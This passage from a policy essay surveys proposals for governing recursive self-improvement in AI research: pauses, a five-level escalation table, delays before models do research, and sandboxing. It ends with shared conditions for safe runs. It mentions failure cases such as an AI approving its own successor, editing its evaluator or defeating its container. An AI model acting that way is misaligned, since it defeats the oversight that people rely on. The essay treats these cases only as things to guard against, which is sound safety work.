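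Other proposals differ over who should decide and how long a delay should last. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026), OpenAI argued in the same week that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single laboratory should control the pace. In July the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. A statement that Jack Clark reprinted in his newsletter says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately set the pace of progress across the frontier.

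Critics question both Anthropic's motives and the prospects for a pause. Scientific American points out that Anthropic made its call days after confidentially filing to sell shares, and quotes the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train". Anthropic may well benefit from the attention, but that doesn't show whether a pause would be wise. Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) raise a more practical objection in *How to govern self-improving AI*. They see no sign of the worldwide, verifiable agreement that a moratorium would need, and conclude that people should also plan for RSI without one.

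The proposed halt would last until people could build superintelligence safely, but somebody would still have to decide how to test whether they could. Waiting would therefore not settle which controls are adequate. The halt would help most if researchers used it to develop containers, evaluations and ways of verifying what other laboratories are doing.

### Safeguards that rise with automation

Several groups want to tie the safeguards to how much of the research AI performs. The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, aims to identify risk thresholds and work out how monitoring should escalate. The institute expects recursive self-improvement (RSI) to emerge through compounding improvements rather than a single breakthrough, and says there is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause.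 In the opening article of *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true RSI and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

A column from the Chinese newspaper Economic Observer, which appeared online as Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), goes further and proposes five levels.

| Level | What the AI does | Proposed safeguard |
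|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary help with research | No extra limits |
| 2 | Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal | Isolation and saved logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes its structure | Limits on resources and permissions, and compulsory outside tests |
| 4 | Carries out most of the research process | A special licence and continuous audits |
| 5 | Full RSI | No unsupervised development in principle, with the highest security and joint international assessment for every experiment |

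The column would also split the loop so that no single system proposes a change, makes it and judges the result. This addresses the case in which an AI approves its own successor.

The levels in the table are hard to apply. Claude collaborates on nearly all of Anthropic's AI research and development but leads only about a quarter of it. An inspector who counted collaboration might place the company at level 4, which requires a licence, while one who counted only the work Claude leads might choose level 3, which does not. Researchers also doubt that anyone can draw such lines well. In a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. One participant thought that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the intelligence explosion that people are worried about.

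Another approach is to slow the recursion. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Lifland and colleagues to cap the compute used for capabilities research and require a delay before a new model may do AI research. Suppose a laboratory takes two months to build each generation, and each model must wait four months before it helps to build the next. Each generation then takes six months, and would still take at least four however fast the AI worked. The delay also gives people time to test a model before it influences its successor. The laboratory would have to keep the model away from AI research throughout the delay, which is difficult when nearly all its staff use AI.

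A developer could also redirect its resources. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, suggests setting thresholds for research activities that are likely to pose severe risks. Once a developer crossed a threshold, incentives would lead it to shift compute and staff to useful applications or to making automated research safer. This would cost the developer less than a halt, so it may be easier to adopt. However, safety research can also produce methods that make models more capable.

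*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends running the experiments in strict sandboxes, with no access to the outside web and no way for agents to obtain their own computing resources. Ginns and colleagues outline a proposal from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that adapts risk management from other safety-critical industries so that people keep oversight of automated AI research.

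### Where the positions agree

These writers have not signed a common list, and those who favour a halt would regard any list as incomplete. But their arguments support several of the same conditions:

- The system cannot change the container, the stopping rule, the logs or the tests that judge it. A loop that can edit its own evaluator gives no reliable evidence about anything else.
- The run has fixed limits on time and resources, and the system has no means of obtaining more. The team chooses the container for the most capable version the run might produce.
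- Every new version counts as untrusted until the team has tested that version, against a fixed standard and not only against its parent.
- People who understand the work decide whether anything leaves the container, and they have enough time and independence to refuse.
- The controls become stricter as people do less of the research, and the team has agreed in advance what would make it stop.

A short experiment can meet these conditions with existing tools if a model with fixed weights rewrites its scaffold and the team then deletes what it produced, provided the model isn't skilled enough to defeat the container. Research that produces a successor for release can meet some of the conditions, but the team has to know much more about the successor before releasing it. A closed loop cannot meet the fourth condition because the people who would decide are no longer involved.
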